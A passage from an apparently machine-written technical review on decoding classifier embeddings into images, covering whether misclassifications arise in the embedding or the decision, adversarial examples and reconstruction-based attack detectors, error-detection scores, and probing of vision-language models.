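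Many errors on ImageNet are also hard to judge by eye. More than a hundred of its classes are dog breeds. If a network mistakes one terrier for another, the reconstruction should show a terrier whether it follows the true class or the predicted one, and at 64 by 64 pixels the difference may not be visible. Other images are mislabeled or contain several objects, so the "wrong" answer may describe the image quite well. The informative errors are those where the true and predicted classes look very different.

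### Passing the reconstructions back through the classifier

Teterwak and colleagues ran a re-encoding test on 500 pictures from 50 classes. The table shows how often a reconstruction received the same class as the original, separately for correctly classified and misclassified pictures.

| Network | Original classified correctly | Original misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-152 | 54% | 35% |
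| Standard ResNet-152 | 49.3% | 29.9% |

The test seems to check whether the network gives the reconstruction the same class as it gave the original, even if that class was wrong. If the network had classified a dog as a cat, the reconstruction would match only if it was also classified as a cat. The wording is ambiguous, though, because the paper uses "ground truth" for the original picture, and the term more often means the true label. If it means the true label here, the last column gives the percentage of misclassified pictures whose reconstructions the network classified correctly. For pictures that the network had classified correctly, both readings give the same count.

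On the more likely reading, about two thirds of the misclassified pictures changed class after reconstruction, although the reconstructions looked faithful to people. One reason is that the network chooses among 1,000 classes, some of which differ only in the markings on a coat or the shape of an ear. A person can accept a reconstruction as the same dog even if it has lost the detail that distinguishes the breed. Networks also respond to patterns that people don't notice, and the decoder wasn't trained to produce images that give the right logits.

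A reconstruction is also more likely to change class if the original was close to a decision boundary. In the small network, a picture with a total brightness of 3.1 is only 0.1 above the threshold for class A, so a reconstruction that is too dark by 0.2 falls in class B. A picture with a total brightness of 4 would stay in A after the same error. Misclassified pictures probably tend to be close to a boundary, so their reconstructions would change class more often even if they were as accurate as those of correctly classified pictures.

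The gap of 19 points between correct and misclassified pictures is therefore hard to interpret, although it is probably not due to chance. The paper does not give the size of each group, but if the network had classified 350 of the 500 pictures correctly, the gap would be about four standard errors. To test whether the reconstructions of misclassified pictures are really worse, one could compare the distances between the original and re-encoded logits, or compare only pictures with the same difference between their top two scores.

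The difference between the two networks is much less certain. They differ by only about 5 points in each column, roughly one standard error for groups of that size. Teterwak and colleagues nevertheless call the two networks' results very different, and infer that inversion preserves the features used for classification better in the robust network.

### Digits that turn into other digits

Some studies of simpler images have found that reconstructions of misclassified images do resemble the wrongly predicted class. In *Style Memory*, Wiyatno and Orchard (2018) trained a network both to classify handwritten digits and to redraw them. Its last layer outputs ten class probabilities and a "style memory" of 16 numbers, meant to capture details such as the slant of the strokes. The decoder redraws the digit from all 26 numbers. Training minimises the classification loss plus 0.05 times the squared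 pixel error.

The network classified an image of a 3 as a 5 with 71% confidence. The reconstruction looked more like a 5, with a hint of a 3. When Wiyatno and Orchard set the probability of "3" to 100% and left the style memory unchanged, the reconstruction looked more like a 3. They saw similar changes with misclassified letters.

The hint of a 3 could come from the remaining 29% of the probability, or from the style memory, which is not entirely independent of the class. In one example, 46 of the 97 digits with the most similar style memories were 3s, compared with about ten expected by chance. Still, the decoder depends heavily on the class probabilities, so a mistake in them shows up in the reconstruction.

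This dependence is stricter in capsule networks. The last layer has a group of neurons, called a capsule, for each class. Each capsule outputs a vector whose length is the probability that the class is present and whose direction describes its form, such as the thickness of a digit's strokes. The decoder normally receives only the longest vector, with the others set to zero.

In *Pushing the Limits of Capsule Networks*, Nair, Doshi and Keselj (2017) decoded each capsule other than the one for the predicted class. When the network was confidently right, these capsules produced no meaningful picture, but for most errors the capsule for the true class produced one. The layer therefore still contained a usable description of the true class, which the decoder would normally never receive. The misclassified images were also ambiguous to people, such as a digit between a 3 and a 5 and a shirt that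 could have been a T-shirt. Nair and colleagues later added a warning that the code they had built on differs from the original capsule design.

The decoders in Schneider and Vlachos (2022), *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, receive no such summary of the predicted class. They invert a fixed, ordinary classifier one layer at a time, using squared pixel error. For comparison, Schneider and Vlachos trained an autoencoder of the same design, whose encoder could learn whatever helped reconstruction. If the autoencoder reproduces a detail that the classifier's decoder does not, the classifier probably discarded that detail.

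A small ResNet misclassified a 9 as a 7. The reconstruction from the third-to-last layer still looked like a 9, but its loop was not fully closed. At the next layer, the opening was wider and the digit was harder to tell from a 7. At the last layer, it had become a 7. Reconstructions of misclassified clothing images also changed gradually into other items.

The autoencoder reproduced most digits almost perfectly, but its last-layer reconstruction of this 9 also differed visibly from the original. Part of the final change may therefore come from compressing the image into ten numbers. Average pixel error also rose sharply between the second-to-last layer and the last, from 0.015 to 0.172 for the ResNet on digits and from 0.0004 to 0.019 for the autoencoder. These averages include all test digits, so they don't show whether misclassified digits had larger errors.

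The network misclassified a CIFAR-100 photograph of a black girl, and the reconstruction from the last layer shows a white woman. Across the layers, her hair first took on a look more common in the training data, and then her skin colour changed. Schneider and Vlachos conclude that the classifier does not use less common features, such as her hair, to identify a person. However, a decoder trained on squared error favours the more common appearance whenever the embedding does not specify one.

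### Why the decoder's input matters

Most of the disagreement with Teterwak and colleagues probably comes from differences in what the decoders receive. A capsule decoder receives only a description of the image as a member of the predicted class, so it can hardly produce an image of another class. The style-memory decoder receives more information, but it has learned to take the class from ten probabilities, which are nearly always right during training.

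At the last layer, Schneider and Vlachos decode logits (class scores), as Teterwak and colleagues do, but there are only ten for digits and 100 for CIFAR-100, compared with 1,000 for ImageNet. If eight in ten training digits with roughly the same ten scores are 7s and the other two are 9s, a least-squares decoder will return a blend that looks mostly like a 7, even when the picture is a 9. With 1,000 scores, far fewer training pictures have roughly the same scores as a given picture. The highest score is then only a small part of the information the decoder receives, and the rest can determine colours and shapes. Earlier layers also have more numbers than the last one, which fits the reconstructed 9 still looking like a 9 at those layers.

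The result also depends on the image. A few pixels separate a 9 with an open loop from a 7, so a small error in the reconstruction can change the class, whereas a photograph of a fire engine can lose a good deal of detail and still show a fire engine. The loss functions also differ, since Teterwak and colleagues used an adversarial loss, which does not reward averages. No study has varied the decoder's input and its loss separately on the same misclassified images, so how much each contributes is unknown. The studies in which the class shifted all rely on a few published examples.

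### Pictures altered to fool the classifier

Teterwak and colleagues also reconstructed adversarial examples, which they made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes whether a slight increase or decrease in each colour value would raise the classifier's loss, and then moves every value by the same amount, $\varepsilon$, in that direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\right)$$

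With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no pixel value changed by more than 0.1, which is a tenth of the brightness range if the values run from 0 to 1.

Small changes can have a large effect because they add up. The small network puts (2, 1.1, 2) in class A because its total brightness is 3.1. Lowering both brightness values by 0.1 reduces the total to 2.9 and changes the class to B. In a 64 by 64 colour picture, an attack can shift all 12,288 values in the direction that most disrupts the classification.

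Teterwak and colleagues chose pictures for which the attack succeeded on both the robust and the standard ResNet. The robust network's reconstructions seemed to lose little fidelity. They kept the objects' shapes and other visual elements, and looked about as good as reconstructions of ordinary misclassified pictures. Some of the standard network's reconstructions changed much more. For example, the reconstruction of an attacked fire engine had a different colour and shape, and no longer looked like a fire engine.

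This comparison also has no numerical score, and the choice of pictures could favour the robust network. Attacks succeed less often on that network, so the pictures on which they do succeed may already have been close to a decision boundary, where a small change in the logits is enough to change the class. The pictures from successful attacks on the standard network need not have started so close.

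The standard network's ordinary errors still gave good reconstructions, so misclassification alone doesn't explain the drift. After an ordinary error, the true class may still have one of the highest scores, whereas FGSM can push the logits far past the decision boundary because it takes the full step even when a much smaller one would have changed the label. The decoder may also add to the drift, because it was trained only on logits from unaltered photographs, and an attacked image's logits may be unlike any of these.

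Bordes and colleagues ran a test similar to an earlier one by Rombach and colleagues, but decoded the last embedding instead of the logits. They compared a supervised ResNet-50 with two trained without labels, one with SimCLR and the other with a related method, SwAV. These self-supervised networks had a final layer trained on labels so that there was a classifier to attack. They applied FGSM at several strengths to a picture of a dog and drew samples from their diffusion decoder, RCDM.

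The dog in the samples turned into a lion with the supervised network, but with the self-supervised networks it remained a dog until the alterations to the picture were visible to people. The attack on the supervised network had therefore changed the embedding from which the class scores are computed, not just the scores.

One possible cause is that supervised training leaves less in the embedding beyond what separates the classes, so a push towards "lion" changes most of the information available to the decoder. A self-supervised embedding also records many details of the dog that the final layer may not use. But the decoders were not equally accurate. In the ranking test described earlier, which ranked images by their closeness to a sample, the original picture had an average rank of 5.65 for the supervised network and 1.01 for SwAV. Some of the lion in the supervised reconstruction may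 therefore be due to decoder error. FGSM is also a weak, single-step attack, and stronger ones might move the self-supervised embeddings too.

### Detecting attacks by reconstruction error

A decoder whose reconstructions follow the predicted class reveals little about what else the network encoded, but it can help detect attacks. For example, if an attacked image still looks like a 6 but the network classifies it as a 1 and the decoder reconstructs a 1, the mismatch between the input and the reconstruction may indicate an attack.

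Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, built a detector on this principle using capsule networks. When an attack made the network read a 6 and a 9 as a 1, both reconstructions looked like a 1. The detector computes the distance between the input $x$ and the reconstruction $r$ from the winning capsule $v_{f(x)}$, and flags the input if

$$\lVert r(v_{f(x)}) - x \rVert_2 > \theta.$$

They set the threshold $\theta$ so that 95% of ordinary validation pictures fall below it. The detector therefore wrongly flags about 5% of ordinary pictures, but setting it up requires no examples of attacks.

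*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) compared a capsule network and two convolutional networks with this threshold. The convolutional networks differed in what the decoder received from the layer before the logits. In the masked version, that layer has a separate group of numbers for each class, and the decoder receives only the group for the predicted class. In the unmasked version, the decoder receives the whole layer.

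The table shows the percentage of attacked images that were classified as the attacker's chosen class and escaped detection. PGD repeats FGSM in small steps, and Carlini–Wagner is a stronger attack that searches for a small alteration. The last three columns show a version of PGD that also optimizes for low reconstruction error. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Network | PGD, MNIST | Carlini–Wagner, MNIST | Detector-aware PGD, MNIST | Detector-aware PGD, FashionMNIST | Detector-aware PGD, SVHN |
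|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | 0 | 2 | 33.7 | 29.8 | 79.2 |
| Convolutional, masked | 0 | 8 | 68.1 | 84.4 | 97.9 |
| Convolutional, unmasked | 0 | 47 | 71.2 | 88.4 | 99.3 |

The decoder's input had the clearest effect on Carlini–Wagner attacks, which escaped detection about six times as often when the decoder received the whole layer rather than a masked version. The unmasked layer probably still describes the original digit, so the reconstruction stays closer to the input and the mismatch is harder to detect.

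An attacker who knows about the detector can often defeat it by also aiming for a low reconstruction error. This makes the attack harder, and on MNIST the share of attacked images that the capsule network put in the attacker's chosen class fell from 86% to 50.7%. But the detector missed two thirds of those successful attacks, and it missed nearly all of the successful attacks on SVHN.

These figures somewhat overstate the capsule network's failures. Frosst and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both found that many of the altered pictures that fooled it resembled the class the attacker chose. For example, some house numbers altered to be read as 0 also looked like a 0 to people. Such a picture is no longer adversarial in the usual sense, and a detector is arguably right not to flag it.

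Qin and colleagues also ran the detector on unaltered MNIST digits, which gives a rare numerical comparison between correctly classified and misclassified images. The capsule network and the unmasked convolutional network each misclassified 0.6% of the digits. The detector missed a third of the capsule network's errors (0.2% of all digits) and two thirds of the convolutional network's (0.4%). So even the unmasked decoder had an unusually large reconstruction error for about a third of the misclassified digits, although the threshold flags only about 5% of digits overall.

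The fractions are rough because the percentages are rounded and each network makes only about 60 errors in 10,000 digits. They still suggest that misclassified digits are harder to reconstruct, even from a whole layer. The embedding may not be the cause, since an unusually written digit is hard for both the classifier and the decoder. But the result is a reason to measure the difference for ImageNet pictures instead of judging it by eye.

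The detector would not be much use for finding ordinary mistakes. If it flagged 5% of 10,000 digits, only about 40 of those 500 would be errors by the capsule network. It also misses some kinds of damage. When Qin and colleagues blurred the digits, the capsule network misclassified 10.3% of them, and the detector missed two fifths of those errors. Decoders trained on squared error tend to produce blurry pictures, which may be why a blurred digit doesn't stand out.

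Detection is harder still for photographs. Frosst and colleagues warn that two photographs can have similar content but very different pixels, so pixel distance will not carry over to CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Qin and colleagues add that a class capsule cannot be expected to describe the background, which takes up much of a typical ImageNet picture. But they extended the detector to CIFAR-10 with a deeper decoder, and masking again improved detection.

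A small pixel distance can be misleading too. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) describes a test in which Muse, a model that generates pictures from text, reconstructed a picture of a bottle with the texture of a bear under 16 different labels. Some of the closest reconstructions were for the labels "airplane", "car" and "truck". Muse apparently could not make a realistic version for these labels, so it left the picture almost unchanged.

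Other detectors give the decoder part or all of the image along with the predicted class. *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021) keeps the first few pixels and generates the rest one by one to fit the predicted label. If the label is wrong, it conflicts with the kept pixels and the reconstruction is poor. *MixDefense* (2021) gives its generator the whole image and the predicted label, and replaces pixel distance with a learned measure of content similarity.

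Another approach compares classes instead of pixels. The network should give a picture and its reconstruction the same class, a property known as cycle consistency. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020), a detector based on this property wrongly flagged 33.46% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures when used with an ordinary capsule network. The researchers therefore added a loss for cycle consistency during training. With this detector and two others, the new network caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms.

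## Whether errors arise in the embedding or in the decision

Teterwak and colleagues attribute their classifiers' errors to badly placed decision boundaries, not to the embedding. Their evidence is that a decoder can faithfully reconstruct misclassified images from their embeddings. They reason that a decoder could hardly reconstruct a dog from an embedding that described a cat, so the embedding must describe the dog, and the error must come from the step that turns the embedding into a class label.

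The argument that errors arise in the decision starts from a judgement by eye that reconstructions of misclassified pictures are faithful. When fed back through the classifier, however, these reconstructions kept their class less often than those of correctly classified pictures. A faithful picture is also weak evidence of a sound embedding, since quite different embeddings can produce nearly the same picture. Inferring a faulty decision boundary from a sound embedding needs the most care, because the embedding here is the list of logits.

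### A boundary that training cannot move

The classifier outputs the class with the highest logit, so in logit space the boundary between "dog" and "cat" lies where their logits are equal. Training changes the logits that an image produces but does not move this boundary. If a picture of a dog produces its highest logit for "cat", the error is already in the logits.

The decision boundary could still be misplaced in an earlier embedding or in pixel space. The claim that it is misplaced in the space of logits has to mean that a different rule, applied to the same logits, would be right more often.

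The small network from earlier sections, which chooses class A when the total brightness is above 3, shows when that is possible. Suppose people put pictures in A whenever the total is above 2.8. The network then misclassifies (1.9, 1, 2), with scores of 4.9 for A and 5 for B. The rule "choose A unless B leads by at least 0.2" would correct this error and all others like it, so the logits are sound and only the decision rule needs to change.

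Now suppose people put a picture in A when its left side is brighter. The pictures (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2) then belong to different classes but have the same logits, so no rule based on the logits can separate them. A decoder would recover the total brightness and the colour equally well in this case and the previous one, so faithful reconstruction of these details doesn't show which case we are in.

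A new rule also has to work on new pictures, since a lookup table could correct any list of known errors. Correcting one error may also cause others. If six of every ten pictures with scores near (4.9, 5) belong to B and four to A, the present rule gets six right, but it would get only four right if the boundary were moved past them. No boundary could avoid the four errors without causing more, because the classes overlap there.

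Some evidence suggests that logits usually describe a misclassified image quite well. In *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019) used an ImageNet classifier whose top answer matched the label for 81% of pictures. The label was among its five highest scores for 95.5%. So in about three quarters of its errors (14.5 of 19 percentage points), the labelled class ranked second to fifth among 1,000 classes. This doesn't provide a better decision rule, though, because always choosing the second-highest score would misclassify the 81% that were right.

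The direct test would be to keep the classifier fixed, train a new decision rule on its logits for some pictures, and measure the new rule's accuracy on others. Teterwak and colleagues report no such test.

### Nearly equal scores, nearly equal pictures

Even if the logits of a misclassified picture are slightly wrong, the reconstruction may not show it. Suppose that two photographs show the same breed of dog, and that their logits differ only in the scores for this breed and a similar one. The first photograph scores 10.2 for the right breed and 10.0 for the other, so its margin is 0.2 and the network gets it right. The second scores 10.0 and 10.2, so its margin is −0.2 and the network gets it wrong. The distance between the two lists of logits is

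$$\sqrt{(10.2 - 10.0)^2 + (10.0 - 10.2)^2} \approx 0.28.$$

That is less than 1% of the typical distance between a picture's logits and its class average, which is about 43 in the standard and robust ResNets. The noise test described earlier moved the logits about 80 times as far, and reconstructions from the robust network still showed which picture they came from. Teterwak and colleagues also report that small changes to the logits produce small changes in the reconstruction. Such a decoder will produce nearly the same image of a dog for both photographs, whatever caused the error.

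This works even when the margin isn't tiny. Raising the true class's score by $m/2$ and lowering the other by $m/2$ brings a picture with a margin of $-m$ to the boundary between its two top classes, and moves the logits by only $m/\sqrt{2}$. With a margin of −5, the network gives the wrong class about 150 times the probability of the right one, yet the boundary is only 3.5 away, or 8% of the typical distance within a class.

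This is an inference, and Teterwak and colleagues do not report margins, so it is unclear how many of the errors in their study were near misses. A decoder could also respond more strongly to changes along the few directions that separate two classes than to random noise of the same size, because those directions strongly affect what the picture should show.

Comparing correctly classified and misclassified pictures with margins of equal size would test this explanation, along with the similar one for the lower re-encoding agreement. If pictures with margins between 0 and 1 give no better results than those with margins between −1 and 0, misclassification has no effect beyond that of being close to the boundary. Pictures with large negative margins would be the most informative. If a dog that scores far higher for "cat" is still reconstructed as a recognisable dog, the logits contain much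 more information about the animal than the wrong answer suggests.

### Errors that are not errors

In some cases, the label is wrong or incomplete and the network's answer is acceptable. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every mistake that a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters made on a set of about 20,000 ImageNet pictures. Its top answer matched the standard ImageNet label 89.5% of the time. Earlier researchers had listed all the labels they considered acceptable for these pictures, and by that more generous standard the network made 676 apparent mistakes.

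Of these predictions, 221 were new to the dataset's compilers. A panel of five reviewers accepted the network's answer or rejected the label for 140 of them. To decide whether a yellow car was a taxi, for example, they identified the city from a bridge in the background and looked up what its taxis looked like. They then re-examined the remaining cases. In total they removed 298 of the 676 cases, leaving 378, because the network was right, the case was unclear or the label was faulty.

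If the network's 10.5% error rate on the standard labels also holds for this set, roughly 2,000 of its answers disagreed with those labels, and only about a fifth of these were real mistakes. The ResNets that Teterwak and colleagues studied are weaker, so a larger share of their errors should be real. But Vasudevan and colleagues cite estimates that about 20% of ImageNet's validation pictures have more than one valid label and that nearly 6% of labels are wrong, which affects every classifier. When an answer is counted as wrong only because of the label, a faithful reconstruction is to be expected, since the network made no mistake.

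The reviewers sorted the 378 real mistakes into four kinds.

| Kind of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar classes confused | 64.0% | A wall clock called a sundial |
| An object outside ImageNet's classes, taken for a similar one | 14.3% | A chinchilla called a hamster |
| An answer that the surroundings suggest, or one unlike the labelled object | 13.8% | "Desktop computer" for a desk with a screen and a mouse |
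| An unusual member of its class | 7.9% | A stove called a hamper |

Most real mistakes were thus between things that look alike, and these mistakes are the hardest to judge from a reconstruction. The reviewers still judged 40.7% of the mistakes to be major, meaning obviously wrong to a person who knew the classes. In one, the network classified a picture of dough as a jigsaw puzzle.

Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 major errors made by several leading networks in a test set called ImageNet-M. These images would test the argument better than randomly chosen errors, because dough and a jigsaw puzzle are easier to tell apart in a reconstruction than two dog breeds are.

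### Retraining only the last layer

Errors caused by an object's background allow a direct test of whether a new decision rule would help. If nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass and nearly all the camels on sand, a network can do well by relying on the ground, and will label a cow on a beach a camel. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that changing only the last layer can repair such a network.

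Deep feature reweighting replaces the last layer of a trained network and keeps the other layers fixed. It trains the new layer on a small set of pictures in which every combination of class and background is equally common. The background doesn't predict the animal in these pictures, so the new layer has to use the animal itself. This can only work if the embedding already describes the animal.

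Suppose class A in the small network consists of pictures with a total brightness above 3, but nearly all the training pictures in A also have a colour above 3. The last layer might learn to use colour alone, and would then put (3, 1, 2), whose embedding is (4, 2), in class B. If that layer were retrained on a balanced set, it would use total brightness and choose A. The embedding would still be (4, 2), so the error was in the decision.

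Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical data. They agree that it can improve accuracy for the groups the network classifies worst, such as the cows on beaches, but found that the retrained network remained susceptible to misleading correlations. The errors therefore came at most partly from the decision. If one number in the embedding depends on both the animal and the ground, for example, no weighting of that number can separate the two. Building the balanced set also requires knowing which group each picture belongs to. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) aims to remove this requirement.

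These experiments support Teterwak and colleagues only indirectly, because they concern the last embedding before the logits. The new layer that computes new logits can use differences in the embedding that the old logits did not reflect. Yang and colleagues' experiment with merged classes supports this, since a linear classifier could recover from the last embedding a distinction that the network's own labels had never required. An embedding can therefore be sound even when the logits computed from it are wrong. The evidence also concerns only one kind of error, which made up at most 13.8% of the vision transformer's real mistakes.

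### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models do more processing between the embedding and the answer. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a language model processes these together with a question and writes a reply. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two parts on six visual tasks, such as choosing which of four marked points corresponds to a reference point on another object.

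The complete models often did no better than chance, although their encoders contained the necessary information. Fu and colleagues also extracted answers from the visual vectors at every layer of the complete model, about as accurately as from the encoder alone. The information was therefore still present in the model, but the replies did not reflect it. They followed the same biases that the models show when they receive no picture. Fu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret the encoder's output.

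This kind of evidence is strong when the gap in accuracy is large. If a direct reading of the vectors is right for 85% of pictures and the complete model is right for 50%, then for at least 35% of pictures the model is wrong even though the right answer can be read from the vectors. The readings can be simple. In *Sophon* (2026), linear classifiers trained on fixed embeddings identified spatial directions with about 85% accuracy for each of three encoders, two trained on pictures paired with text and one on pictures alone.

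A failed reading is harder to interpret than a successful one. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested 14 fixed encoders and compared each result with 1,000 runs of the same procedure on shuffled answers, which show how well it does by chance. The paper warns that a result near chance does not prove that the information is absent, because the procedure averaged the features and may have missed it.

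Other studies find that models encode useful information but don't use it in their answers. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, improved accuracy in several families of models without training by masking the image to highlight the regions that deep layers had already identified as evidence. But models don't divide neatly into a good encoder and a language model that uses its output poorly. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that some of the visual information in the language model makes its perception worse. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, deliberately weakened the visual vectors in three models and found that the language model could largely compensate, so a poor embedding doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

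Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, studied individual errors, which relates more closely to the question about misclassified images. Three vision-language models answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Zhang applied the final output step to the language model's internal state at a range of middle layers, to see which answer the model would have given at each point. When the model's final answer was wrong, at least one of these layers yielded the right answer in 74.5% of cases for LLaVA-1.5, 91.0% for Qwen2.5-VL and 68.5% for InternVL3.

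These shares are weaker evidence than they appear that the models had the right answer and lost it. The middle layers were right in 95% to 100% of cases when the model had wrongly answered "no", but in under 5% when it had wrongly answered "yes". Layers that favoured "yes" for every picture would produce the same pattern. Of LLaVA's 200 errors, 148 were a wrong "no", so a layer that always gave "yes" would be right for 74% of them, almost exactly the reported share, without any information about the picture. For InternVL3, half of the errors in the paper's own breakdown had no right answer in the middle layers, which does not fit a share of 68.5%. Zhang notes that the breakdown depends on which layers one includes.

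Zhang then tested whether the middle layers influence the final answer by replacing part of the internal state for a misjudged picture with the state from a picture that the model had judged correctly. This corrected none of 50 answers for LLaVA, none of 44 for Qwen and at most one of 50 for InternVL3, whichever layer and position Zhang chose. Zhang concludes that the right answer in the middle layers does not drive the output.

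The design makes that conclusion doubtful. Zhang used only pairs of pictures with different right answers, to avoid copying the right answer across. But there are only two possible answers, so if the model said "no" when the right answer was "yes", the other picture's right answer must be "no". Copying that picture's state should push the model towards "no", the mistake it had already made, even if the middle layers did control the output.

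Adding the middle-layer scores to the final scores corrected 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers in LLaVA and none of 51 wrong "yes" answers. Any shift towards "yes" would do the same, and would also make some correct "no" answers wrong. Zhang does not claim an overall gain in accuracy.

The results of Fu and colleagues are therefore the better evidence that a model can contain the answer and still get it wrong, but they apply only partly to image classifiers. A language model that follows an encoder has many layers in which errors can arise. An ordinary classifier has only a single linear layer between its last embedding and its logits, and then it just compares the logits. That linear layer was also trained on the same labels as the rest of the classifier, so there is less reason to expect it to ignore useful information.

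### How misclassified images differ

Several measurements on the embedding can distinguish misclassified images from correctly classified ones, so at least some errors leave a mark on it. Researchers usually score these measurements with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

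The simplest measurement is the network's confidence, its highest softmax probability. For Bahat and colleagues' ImageNet classifier, confidence had an AUROC of 0.842. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), it reached 0.923 for a classifier of everyday objects and animals. That classifier was overconfident (on one set of 1,000 pictures, its average confidence was 98.1% and its accuracy 92.4%), but a score can rank errors well even when its values are too high. Confidence is computed from the logits alone, so the logits of correctly and incorrectly classified images do differ. However, confidence mostly reflects how far the top logit is ahead of the others, which is a small part of the information in 1,000 logits and may hardly affect a reconstruction.

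### Stability when the picture changes

Misclassified images also give less stable answers. Bahat and colleagues mirrored a picture or changed it slightly in another way, $t$, and compared the two sets of softmax probabilities $F$:

$$D = \sum_c F_c(x) \log \frac{F_c(x)}{F_c(t(x))}$$

The score $D$ is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they diverge. With mirroring, small colour changes and a slight blur, it had an AUROC of 0.852. A small neural network given the 20 highest scores from the original and its altered versions reached 0.875. The researchers trained this network on a fifth of the validation pictures, using the correct answers, and tested it on the rest.

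$D$ again depends partly on how close a picture is to a decision boundary, so a high $D$ does not necessarily mean that the network is less invariant for that picture. Suppose that mirroring always lowers the first logit of a two-class classifier by 0.4 relative to the second. A picture with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 would go to 0.45 and 0.55, which gives a $D$ of about 0.02. A picture with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 would hardly change, and its $D$ would be about 0.0009, even though its logits shifted by the same amount.

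Mirroring exposed errors even though the classifiers had trained on mirrored pictures. Bahat and colleagues point out that such training rewards the right label for each version separately and doesn't require the two outputs to match. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, error detection worked about equally well whether or not the classifier had trained on mirrored pictures. The mirrored dogs among Teterwak and colleagues' samples therefore don't show that a classifier is invariant to mirroring for every picture. It can treat most pictures and their mirror images alike without doing so for the pictures it gets wrong.

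Adversarial examples were far less stable than ordinary errors. On ImageNet, mirroring alone detected a strong attack with an AUROC of 0.966, counting an answer as wrong only when the correct label was not among the top five. An attacker who knew about the detector could evade it almost every time. Bahat and colleagues then focused the detector's score on the few highest-scoring classes. With mirroring, this cut the attacker's success rate to 53% and forced the attacker to make visible changes to the picture.

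### Distance from other images of the class

Distance in the embedding seems the most direct way to tell whether an error starts there. One common measure uses the average embedding $\mu_c$ of each class in the training set, as Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, describe:

$$d_c(x) = (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

$\phi(x)$ is the last embedding before the logits, and $\Sigma$ describes how much embeddings usually vary around their class average in each direction. A deviation counts for less in a direction where members of the same class often differ. Kim and Yoon use the measure to detect pictures unlike the training data, not misclassified ones. They found that ordinary pictures lie close to one class average and far from all the others, while unfamiliar pictures are not clearly closer to any one average.

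If neural collapse were complete, the network would choose the class whose average embedding is nearest, and all the averages would be the same distance $K$ apart. A misclassified picture would then have to be at least $K/2$ from the average of its true class, because a picture closer than that would be more than $K/2$ from every other average and would be classified correctly. Every error would therefore be an error of the embedding, at least in the sense that the picture lies halfway or more towards another class. Real networks collapse only partly, so this describes a tendency.

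In practice, distance is a worse guide to errors than confidence. In *ShiftGuard*, distance had an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for confidence, and adding distance to a combination of two confidence measures lowered the combination's AUROC to 0.881. That was a single run, but *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) found the same in a much larger comparison. The table gives AUROCs for three ImageNet networks, averaged over 77 sets of blurred, noisy, redrawn or otherwise difficult pictures.

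| Measurement | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Distance to class averages | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Distance to nearest training pictures | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Confidence with embedding size | 0.836 | 0.852 | 0.829 |
| Confidence with leftover distance (CANARY) | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

Embedding size, the sum of the absolute values in the embedding, slightly weakened the ranking in all three networks, but it raised the AUROC for the self-supervised DINOv2 from 0.852 to 0.855.

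Shin and Kim attribute the poor performance of distance to its overlap with confidence. Training arranges the embedding so that the last layer can separate the classes, so distances between classes mostly repeat information already in the confidence. In one test that used only distance, comparing a picture with its predicted class instead of the whole training set raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they added confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points.

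Their own detector, CANARY, therefore removes the 512 directions in which embeddings vary most and keeps the remainder. It measures the distance from this remainder to those of correctly classified training images in the predicted class, then combines that distance with the network's confidence. The combination matched or beat confidence alone in 379 of 385 comparisons across five networks, but the gains in the table are at most 0.009. The embedding therefore contains a little information about misclassification that confidence does not capture. These images are also harder than ordinary ImageNet images, so the figures may not apply to the errors that Teterwak and colleagues reconstructed.

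These measurements only indicate that an answer is probably wrong. They don't provide the right one, so good detection is not evidence that a better decision rule exists. They also miss some errors. Shin and Kim note that CANARY cannot detect an error when the picture's embedding is entirely typical of the wrong class. Such an error would lie entirely in the embedding. A faithful decoder should then draw the wrong object, and comparing the drawing with the original photograph would reveal the error.
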